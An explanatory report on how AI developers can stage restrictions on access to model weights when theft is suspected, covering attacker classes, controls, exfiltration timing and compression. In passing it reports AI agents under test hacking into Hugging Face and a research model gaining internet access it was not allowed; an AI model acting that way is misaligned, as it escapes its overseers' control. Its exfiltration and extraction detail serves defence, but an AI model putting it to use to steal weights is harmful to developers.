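# When to Restrict Access to AI Model Weights During a Suspected Theft

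## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, contains billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model handles text well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer. A company that suspects such a theft has to decide how tightly to restrict access to the weights, usually before it knows whether the suspicion is right. No published work solves that whole problem, but work from AI companies, general computer security and the mathematics of decisions addresses parts of it. A good place to start is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) based on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

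Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) from a finished model. The thief also needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, but may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

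Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when a developer publishes the weights, people run the model on their own hardware, out of the developer's sight, and can remove its safety constraints. A thief could do the same with a model that its developer had chosen not to publish. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that the holder of a stolen weight file can use it immediately, without further research.

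### Where the copies are

A model in use exists in many copies. RAND lists five environments that need protection. The training cluster produces the weights and saves snapshots, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers load trained models to fine-tune them, which means training them a little further. The company runs copies for its own staff. It runs additional copies for customers, who reach the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests and receive answers. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own premises. Any group of machines that answers requests must hold the weights in memory while doing so.

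Unplanned copies of the weights also exist. A backup system may have made one, training may have left old checkpoints behind, or a researcher may have made a temporary copy and forgotten it. The security team may not know about these copies, in which case it cannot restrict access to them. RAND treats stray copies as a separate route of attack and cites the case of Uber, where attackers exploited database backups in a less secure part of the company's systems.

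Attackers can also reach model weights through a company's partners and suppliers. In 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz broke into three services that host AI models for other firms (Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core). According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), they uploaded malicious models, escaped the software partitions that separate customers, and reached other customers' private models and data. In October 2026, criminals breached Fireworks AI, which runs models for thousands of businesses. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers first compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it the next day to reach the company's development systems. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised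 data. Fireworks' customers could not have protected those copies by securing their own machines.

People can use a model without being able to read its weights. When someone chats with a model, the serving machines do calculations with the weights, but the user never sees them, and neither do most employees. RAND observes that most uses do not require unrestricted ability to read the full file, so a company can limit access to a narrow interface. The people who can bypass that interface are mainly engineers who maintain training and serving systems and some researchers. A few others may hold "break glass" access, which bypasses the normal controls in an emergency or for legal compliance. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

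Programs such as training jobs, serving software and backup tools also read the weights, and they depend on layers of code that other companies or volunteers wrote. A flaw in one of those layers can give an attacker whatever access the program has. In January 2024, for instance, researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A malicious program could use it to read data that other programs on the same machine had left in memory, possibly including weights.

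### The decision

A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way a company can disable a stolen password by changing it. The stolen model keeps working even if the developer retrains the original or releases a better one, and nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every copy. Legal demands help a little. NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly available weights, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests. An intelligence service with its own data centre could ignore such a request.

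A restriction, by contrast, can end whenever the developer chooses, but it disrupts work every day it is in place, and lifting it does not recover the lost time. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report of December 2026, a spokesperson for Anthropic said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. Anthropic took these steps to strengthen its defences in general, not to stop a particular theft, so they are only a rough guide to how disruptive an emergency restriction would be, but they do show that tighter security can displace the company's main work.

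In a hypothetical case, an alert fires at two in the morning because an account that normally loads weights onto serving machines has read far more data than usual. An engineer may have started a large deployment and forgotten to announce it, a backup may have failed and restarted, or somebody may be copying the model.

The defender can't directly see whether a theft is under way and has to infer it from logs, alerts and sometimes a threat report, which is a warning from an outside source such as a government agency or another company. Any of these signals can appear when nothing is wrong, and a careful thief may set off none of them. The defender uses them to estimate the probability that a theft is under way, given everything observed so far. The defender then chooses a restriction, anywhere from extra checks on the account to isolating the systems that hold the weights, and can revise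 the choice as more evidence arrives. The defender can err by restricting access when there is no theft, or by restricting it too little when there is one.

| | A theft is under way | No theft is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict access** | The theft may stop, though the thief may also notice and change plans | The company loses research and service for nothing |
| **Carry on as normal** | The weights may be gone for good | Work continues |

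The permanent loss in the lower left corner does not justify restricting access after every odd-looking event. A large company sees such events all the time, and if it isolated its systems after each one, it could rarely operate. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the clearest proof of a theft may be the completed transfer. The decision therefore depends on how strong the signals are, how fast the weights could leave, and how much each restriction would disrupt the business.

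### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much to worry also depends on who the attacker might be, and most of the field uses RAND's terms to describe this. RAND's 2024 study describes 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar from ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve bribery, tampering with suppliers, eavesdropping or, in the extreme case, a military takeover of the data centre. The study then sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. The table condenses the definitions of these classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

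| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate, or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | SL3 |
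| | An insider, with far fewer resources | Far less | Significant legitimate access | SL3 |
| Leading cyber institution, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, including legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| Top institution, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

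The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes of attacker, so a system at SL3 can probably stop the third class but not the fourth. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it. SL2 is largely good industry practice applied everywhere, and its threat model excludes insiders. SL3 addresses insider threats by authorising fewer people, storing the weights centrally and using interfaces that make copying hard. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and RAND judged it unattainable in 2024.

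The levels are based on experts' estimates of how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, assuming the target is an average technology company with only basic defences. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance (RAND, 2024). An attack counts as successful if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if many steps remain, so 80 percent is not the probability of losing the model. The scores also represent roughly the middle of expert opinion, not measured frequencies. Experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states, which a frontier developer has most reason to fear.

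Still, the framework helps with the timing question. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a report that both companies were at or just below SL3. If that is right, neither can count on its standing defences to keep out a capable state, so a good deal depends on noticing an intruder and acting in time. The levels include monitoring and incident response teams, but they contain no rule for how much suspicion should trigger which restriction.

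### What each kind of thief still has to do

An outsider who breaks in has the most steps left to complete. Intruders often get malicious code onto an office laptop, but that alone gains them little. They still have to find the weights, gain wider permissions, reach a machine that can read the weights and obtain the decryption key if the file is encrypted. They then have to exfiltrate the weights, which means moving them out of the organisation's systems without permission. Each step gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion, though RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

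Stolen credentials reduce the work an outsider must do to reach the weights. They include passwords, access keys and the small files that keep a user logged in, and they let an attacker pass as an employee. How much work remains depends on whose credentials they are. An administrator's password may lead almost directly to the weights, while a salesperson's may open nothing useful, and the attacker then has to work up to a better account. The same outsider often uses both software flaws and stolen credentials at different stages of an attack. The breach of the password manager LastPass, an example from general computer security in RAND's list, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. The attackers used the flaw to record the employee's keystrokes and then logged in with the captured password.

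Insiders misuse legitimate access, so they may not need to break in or steal a password. An engineer who works on the serving systems knows where the weights are and may know what the company monitors. To steal them, the engineer still has to make a copy that the job does not require and get it out, over the network or on a storage device. At SL3, the company tries to block those steps by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them and by requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. RAND puts insiders in the third class of attacker, but the class is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular insider is. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and planting candidates in jobs, so an insider may have a state's resources behind them.

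However they get in, attackers have to move a lot of data out to steal the full weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND assumes that this size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. But an encryption key is tiny, and someone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. Many experts think it is infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use or radio emissions, but a key could leak that way.

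### Copying a model and imitating it

News reports sometimes use "stealing a model" to mean distillation, in which somebody sends a model many questions through its ordinary API, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The weights never leave the developer's machines. The imitation may be very good, but the imitator has to pay to train it and does not get the original.

Model extraction falls between the two. An attacker tries to calculate the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models through normal API access. It is much less clear whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model this way, and opinions among the experts RAND consulted ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

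RAND's catalogue of 38 attack vectors reasonably includes distillation and extraction, but a developer choosing a restriction has to distinguish them from copying the weight file. Distillation shows up as customer traffic, perhaps spread over many accounts, and the remedy is to limit queries or close accounts. Locking down the storage that holds the weights would do nothing to stop it. If someone is copying the weight file, closing customer accounts probably won't help.

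Research secrets can also be stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some valuable training techniques are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation, which no limit on data transfer will stop. Weights are easier to protect in this one respect, because nobody can memorize terabytes of data.

### Why so few thefts are public

Very few cases of stolen frontier weights are public. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. The Fireworks breach is a more recent case involving weights, but the reports do not list a frontier developer's flagship model among the losses. ynet found no evidence in the December 2026 reporting that Chinese hackers had stolen models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

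Such thefts may be more common than public reports suggest, because victims may not notice a copy being made, or may notice and keep quiet. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of reporting by the New York Times, describes how an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, and the story came out more than a year later. No report says the intruder reached any weights, so the case is evidence about disclosure rather than weight theft. Governments also keep attacks secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

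Even a company that discloses a breach may be wrong about its extent at first. Fireworks initially reported no evidence that intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. After more investigation, it acknowledged that the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for some accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

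The public record probably covers thefts by criminals better than thefts by states, because criminals often sell or publish what they take, while states have every reason to use a stolen model quietly. The small number of public cases is roughly what we would expect whether states rarely steal weights or do so more often and keep it secret. This does not show that thefts are common. But a developer facing its first serious alert has no reliable count of past thefts, so it has to judge how likely a theft is from who would want this particular model and what they could do to get it.

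## Which restrictions can be staged, and what does each cost?

A developer that suspects a theft can only use the controls its systems already support. Staff can tighten some of these in minutes, but others depend on special chips or buildings that the company must have bought before the alert. Nearly all of these controls come from general computer security, although the size of frontier weights and the number of machines that need them affect how well each one works.

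### Controls on who and what can read the weights

An access list records which people and programs may read a file or log in to a machine. The system refuses anyone who isn't on it. Removing a name takes minutes, so this is usually the quickest way to block one suspicious account. But some systems check the list only at login, so the security team also has to end any open sessions. A company can reduce this problem in advance by granting access for a few hours at a time instead of permanently. OpenAI cut back permanent access in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

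Under a two-person approval rule, a sensitive request waits until a second authorised person agrees to it. Software can enforce the wait, or the company can split a cryptographic secret so that neither half works alone. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes this rule for operations on the most sensitive models, with at least one of the two people holding the company's highest clearance. An intruder with only one stolen account then can't copy the weights. Two employees working together still could, and the US government guidance on which the draft builds suggests rotating the duty to make that harder. The same guidance warns that the rule can hinder an immediate response. To reduce that risk, a company could let one person on duty tighten access but require two to loosen it.

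Hardware security keys are small devices that prove who is logging in, using a secret that never leaves the device, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. The keys don't help if an attacker takes over an employee's laptop after the employee has logged in, which is a good reason to end sessions early when something looks wrong. The company has to hand out the keys beforehand. It can then require everyone to log in again, which takes each person a few minutes.

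A machine with a list of permitted software runs only those programs and checks a digital signature on each one, so an intruder's copying tool won't start. The intruder may still misuse a permitted program, such as a backup tool. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed code near the weights and would ban interactive coding there. A researcher who now types a command, looks at the result and tries another would have to submit each program for testing first. To limit the damage to research, their draft lets people and models run unreviewed experiments in confined environments on the protected network, away from the weights.

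Developers already use several of these controls. Anthropic's May 2025 account of security for its Claude Opus 4 model includes two-person approval for access to weights, limits on which software can run on employees' computers, and limits on outgoing data. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a brief secondary summary, lists approval by several people, encryption of unreleased weights, and restricted outgoing connections among OpenAI's recommended measures. An outsider can't learn from either account how quickly the company could tighten a control during an incident.

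### Controls on where the weights can go

Separated networks put the machines that hold weights behind a few monitored connections, so an intruder on an office laptop can't reach them directly. The strictest version, an air gap, has no outside connection. The SL5 draft air-gaps the whole development network and places "weight enclaves" inside it. Training, fine-tuning and anything else that reads the weights directly would happen within an enclave, and other users would send requests to it. Anthropic has moved partway toward this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. An engineer can close an existing connection in minutes, but separating systems that were developed together is slow because someone has to work out which services depend on which.

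Ordinary encryption protects a weight file on a disk or on its way between machines. But the weights normally sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, because the chips need the actual numbers. Encryption during use, also called confidential computing, reduces this exposure. The weights arrive at the chip encrypted, the chip proves that it is running approved software, and it decrypts them in an area of memory that the host computer cannot read. Even an administrator who controls the host should be unable to copy them.

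Current chips only partly achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of the protection, and that commercial designs don't account for attackers who tamper with the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract the weights. Fixing these weaknesses takes years of work with chip makers, so a company can't add the protection after an alert.

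An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. The SL5 draft would enforce the cap in hardware, partly so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft or an intruder gets past the other defences. The cap relies on the weights being far larger than any legitimate transfer. Chat responses are easily small enough, but the data exchanged when training one model across several sites may be too large. The SL5 draft would send transfers that exceed the cap on encrypted disks, and it acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. It also suggests ways to stay under the cap, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the system. How low to set the cap depends on the size of the weights and how long a theft could go unnoticed.

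Key rotation means replacing the secrets that give access, including passwords, programs' access keys and the encryption keys for the weights. A stolen password stops working once the company has replaced it and closed the sessions that used it. Even after the company changes an encryption key, a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights and the old key can still open that copy. Removing the intruder first matters, because an intruder who is still inside the company's systems when it issues new credentials may take those too. Any program that relies on an old key stops working until it gets the new one, so a company that doesn't know where its keys are used can easily break its own services.

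Disconnection cuts network links or stops the jobs that use the weights. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. If the system goes down, model output also stops. OpenAI built it to stop its own models when they cause concern, and it would not necessarily stop a thief, who could still read the weight file from storage after the job stops. A developer worried about theft needs a comparable way to cut off access to storage and outgoing links.

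### An illustration in four stages

The stages below are an illustration, not a published standard. The times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared and practised. Stage 0 is roughly what a company with good defences does every day, and the higher stages add restrictions as suspicion grows.

| Restriction stage | What changes | What it blocks | Time to switch on | Who loses work | What must exist already |
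|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: normal work | Access lists, hardware security keys, encrypted storage and routine monitoring | Casual misuse and many stolen passwords | Already on | Nobody beyond the usual inconvenience | All of these controls |
| 1: tighter checks | Fresh logins, a second approval for any copy of the weights, a person watching the suspicious account | Use of one stolen session; copying by one person alone | Minutes | A few engineers, who wait for approvals | Security keys, approval software, approvers on call |
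| 2: narrowed access | A much shorter access list, signed software only, a lower egress limit, new credentials | Most accounts, unfamiliar programs and fast transfers | About an hour | Researchers and engineers who work with weights | A tested software list, an adjustable egress limit, a record of which jobs need the weights |
| 3: isolation | Outside links to the weights closed, research and training stopped, customer service possibly stopped too | Theft over the closed links | Minutes or less, but days or weeks to restart everything | Most of the research staff, and perhaps customers | Tested switches, recent checkpoints, a separate way for responders to communicate |

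At stage 1, the engineer on duty ends the sessions of the account that is reading far too much data at two in the morning, and requires a new login and a second approval before it can read more. If the cause is an unannounced deployment, whoever started it loses perhaps half an hour. At stage 2, that account and most others lose access completely, and the company lowers the egress limit. Customers can still use the model as long as the lower limit lets its answers through, but researchers who planned to examine or fine-tune it the next morning have to wait.

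Disconnecting a system can be faster than narrowing access to it, because closing a link takes less thought than deciding which jobs may keep running. The main reason to start at a lower stage is therefore to limit disruption. If an unusually fast transfer is already in progress, a company may have good reason to move the affected system straight to stage 3 and work out the details later. Different systems can also be at different stages. The company could isolate the storage that holds one unreleased model while all other work continues at stage 1.

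Stage 3 is hardest to apply to a model that customers use. RAND assumes in its 2024 study that commercial models must be continuously available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The developer could keep the serving machines connected behind a strict egress limit, or switch customers to an older model whose loss would matter less. Either option needs preparation. Closing network links does not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building, so a company that suspects an insider also has to restrict who can enter.

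### The US military's readiness levels

The US armed forces have used graded readiness levels for computer security since 1999. The original scheme, INFOCON (information operations condition), had five named levels, from Normal up to Delta. A 2006 directive from US Strategic Command replaced the names with numbers, from 5 for routine work to 1 for the highest readiness. It also tied the levels to how often administrators compared their systems with a known good configuration. At level 1, they reloaded the software on key servers, because ordinary comparisons can miss well-hidden intrusions. Most of the extra work fell on administrators, and ordinary users noticed little at the lower levels of readiness.

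CPCON (cyberspace protection condition) later replaced INFOCON and kept the five numbers. Its levels specify which functions take priority: all functions at levels 5 and 4; critical, essential and support functions at 3; critical and essential functions at 2; and only critical functions at 1. This is closer to the four stages above, because at each step from level 4 to level 1 some people's work temporarily loses priority.

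An AI company could usefully copy the ranking of functions. Without one, the security team has to decide during an incident whether a safety evaluation matters more than a product test. But the military levels apply to a whole command or network, often because of a general rise in threat. A developer may suspect a single account, and if it put everyone on the highest level in response, most of the disruption would be unnecessary. The company could also copy INFOCON's practice of repeatedly comparing systems with a known good configuration, since shutting an intruder out does not remove whatever they have left behind.

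### What takes an hour and what takes years

Most of the controls a company can tighten within an hour use equipment it already has. Staff can remove accounts, end sessions, require second approvals, lower an adjustable egress limit, stop jobs and close links. Moving research into a better-protected environment takes weeks or months, and air-gapped sites and suitable chips take years.

The SL5 draft deals mainly with the slowest group. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, published version 0.1 in March 2026 after working with security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It is meant to let developers reach SL5, RAND's level for resisting the most capable states, by 2028 or 2029. A company that has prepared should be able to activate that level within six months of choosing to. That is quick for a change on this scale but too slow to stop a transfer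 that may finish within hours, so SL5 belongs to the preparation for stage 0. A company that had achieved it would have much of stage 3 in place every day and would need fewer emergency measures.

The building requirements explain the long lead time. Thiergart and colleagues want protected areas to have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding against radio emissions. Visitors would pass through two interlocking doors. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter without an escort, and at least two would have to be present at all times. A company can't add any of this to an ordinary office in a week, and vetting the staff also takes time.

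Sources disagree on whether private companies can achieve SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only government has the authority and capabilities SL5 needs, including help in detecting state-sponsored infiltration. It also says that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company that pays. The SL5 draft presents private action as more feasible, but it lists staff vetting as an open question and accepts that companies may need government help with it.

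Strict compartments, in which people know only what their own job requires, are normal in US government programmes. In a 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said they would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She also said that few frontier engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre, and left open whether a company could run a model for users at SL5. These are one expert's judgments, and the task force has since designed its enclaves partly to keep research going outside the strictest zone. There is little public evidence so far of how well this would work.

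### What OpenAI's restrictions cost

OpenAI has provided the best public evidence of how broad restrictions disrupt a frontier developer. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing hacked into Hugging Face, the model-hosting service. OpenAI was trying to contain its own models rather than respond to a suspected theft of weights, but many of the measures would be the same, so the disruption is a reasonable guide to stages 2 and 3.

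OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. As OpenAI described in August, it soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By 18 August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to better-protected environments, with safety and alignment work moving first. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

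OpenAI estimated that closer monitoring added about 20 percent to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) of the models it monitored. If those models needed 1,000 chips, the monitoring would need roughly another 200. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

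OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after monitors found a research model with limited internet access that it should not have had, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that monitors detected the problem about 15 minutes after it began and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, and it revised its procedures as a result. Since it now reports that it can halt output 35 seconds after a decision, most of any future delay is likely to come from reaching the decision. A company preparing for theft should therefore settle who makes the decision and practise making it, as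 well as buying faster shutdown controls.

The September restrictions also led OpenAI to abandon training the model involved and plan a new run. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company acknowledged the pause hurt it competitively. Some of the restrictions became permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. The company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards and accepted that the new requirements slow releases.

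Security work also takes staff away from other projects. In August, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, which attributes the figure to one unnamed person. At Anthropic, dozens of employees have already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others are moving, although UA.News reports that smaller-scale research has continued during the delay to the company's next model.

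Such disruption tempts companies to act late. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is this intense. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Its pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work for days or weeks after a serious incident. They are weaker evidence that it would do the same on suspicion alone, because OpenAI already knew that something had gone wrong when it paused.

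### Know-how outside the weight files

All four stages protect weight files, but an AI company also has secrets stored elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A thief may need only a few lines of code or a glance at a screen. The study identifies 44 ways to attack these insights, compared with 38 for weights in RAND's earlier report.

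Isolating the storage that holds model weights may do little to protect a company's other secrets, as events at OpenAI show. Reuters' sources said most of OpenAI's code sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects. In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including that repository. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights or critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. Isolating the weight storage would not have kept the researchers out of the code. It also would not stop a hidden microphone like the one US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of planting in an executive conference room.

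To protect research insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that no single leak reveals much. The lower of their five security levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would need government support and years of preparation. The restrictions would affect researchers every day and conflict with the open discussion that AI companies use to attract staff and develop ideas.

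The security team has to check what the suspicious account has opened besides the weights. If the account has read training code and research notes, the team needs to restrict the code repository, shared documents and internal chat too, and those restrictions will affect many people who never touch the weights.

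## How quickly could the weights leave?

How long a defender can afford to wait depends on how long the theft will take. The fastest case is an open link, meaning a network connection with no egress limit and nobody checking what passes over it. Suppose the model has 1.8 trillion weights and the file uses 16 bits for each:

1.8 × 10^12 weights × 16 bits = 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes

At 10 gigabits per second, transferring a 3.6-terabyte file of weights takes 48 minutes. Some newer models have more weights, but companies often store each weight in fewer bits. A reader's comment under Rinberg's blog post *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) cites Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion weights for Grok-4. That many weights would take up 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits each, or 3 terabytes at 8 bits, so a few terabytes is still a reasonable size to plan for.

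Forty-eight minutes leaves little time for discussion. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop its run in September 2026. In that time, a thief on an open link could have copied this model three times.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, and nobody took any weights. A 90-minute response would be too slow to stop a 48-minute theft. In a theft that takes two weeks, the weeks before anyone noticed would matter far more than the 90 minutes.

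*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) groups thefts by speed. The fastest finish before a person can intervene, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. Others take days or weeks, which gives an incident team a chance to stop them. The slowest take months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth stealing.

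### Estimating a slow theft

A thief who wants to stay unnoticed can't fill the link. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a thief who has taken over the servers that answer customers and smuggles the weights out in ordinary-looking answers to accounts the thief controls. They estimate the number of days this takes as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

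M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that could carry stolen data.

In the text-only case, each account receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the output. That is 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 0.6 gigabytes. At that rate, stealing the full 3.6 terabytes would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the thief first compressed the weights to 1/32 of their size, it would take about 188 days.

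The thief also has to avoid detection on each of those T days. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance of finishing is (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1 percent, which gives the thief a 0.25 percent chance of finishing in the uncompressed case and an 83 percent chance in the compressed one. If p is 1 percent, the chance in the compressed case falls to 15 percent. When p is small, the chance of finishing depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T, so making detection ten times as likely each day lowers it about as much as making the theft take ten times as long.

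How quickly the weights could leave also depends heavily on the type of output. The table applies the formula to the paper's four kinds of use, with the same number of accounts and the same usable share.

| What each account receives per day | Time for full-size weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
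| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image per account shortens the theft more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from the systems that send finished images, sound and video to users. A thief on the language model's servers would then be limited to roughly the text-only rate.

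The estimate of 200,000 accounts is probably high. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and one network that ran more than 20,000 at once. With 20,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take 1,875 days instead of 188. But fraudulent accounts can be much busier than average ones. Those three campaigns averaged more than 600 exchanges per account. If each of the 20,000 accounts received ten times as much text, the theft would again take 188 days. A company should therefore use its own traffic records in the formula, not the average user's ten pages.

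### How small can a useful copy be?

The 32-fold compression is an assumption about a very large model, but Brown and colleagues tested accuracy on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model, trained the restored copy a little further to repair some of the damage, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

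| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points at 14-fold compression and about 8 points at 28-fold. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold, but the two results are hard to compare because it received 50 million tokens of repair training and the smaller model received a billion.

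Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better. In one family of models, the error in the restored weights was lower for larger models, and for Llama-3-70B (70 billion weights) it stayed very low even at 160-fold compression. But they did not test how well the compressed Llama model answered questions, so the 160-fold figure is an extrapolation from errors in the weights. Applying 32-fold compression to a model with 1.8 trillion weights is also an extrapolation.

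If a frontier model could be compressed only 14-fold without much damage, the text-only theft would take about 431 days. The thief's chance of finishing would be 65 percent if p were 0.1 percent, and about 1 percent if p were 1 percent. These odds are much better for the defender than in the 32-fold case, but 65 percent is still a high risk.

Attempts to make models harder to compress have had little effect so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model for this purpose and made it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Even a 10 percent increase would extend the time needed to take the weights out from 188 days to only about 206.

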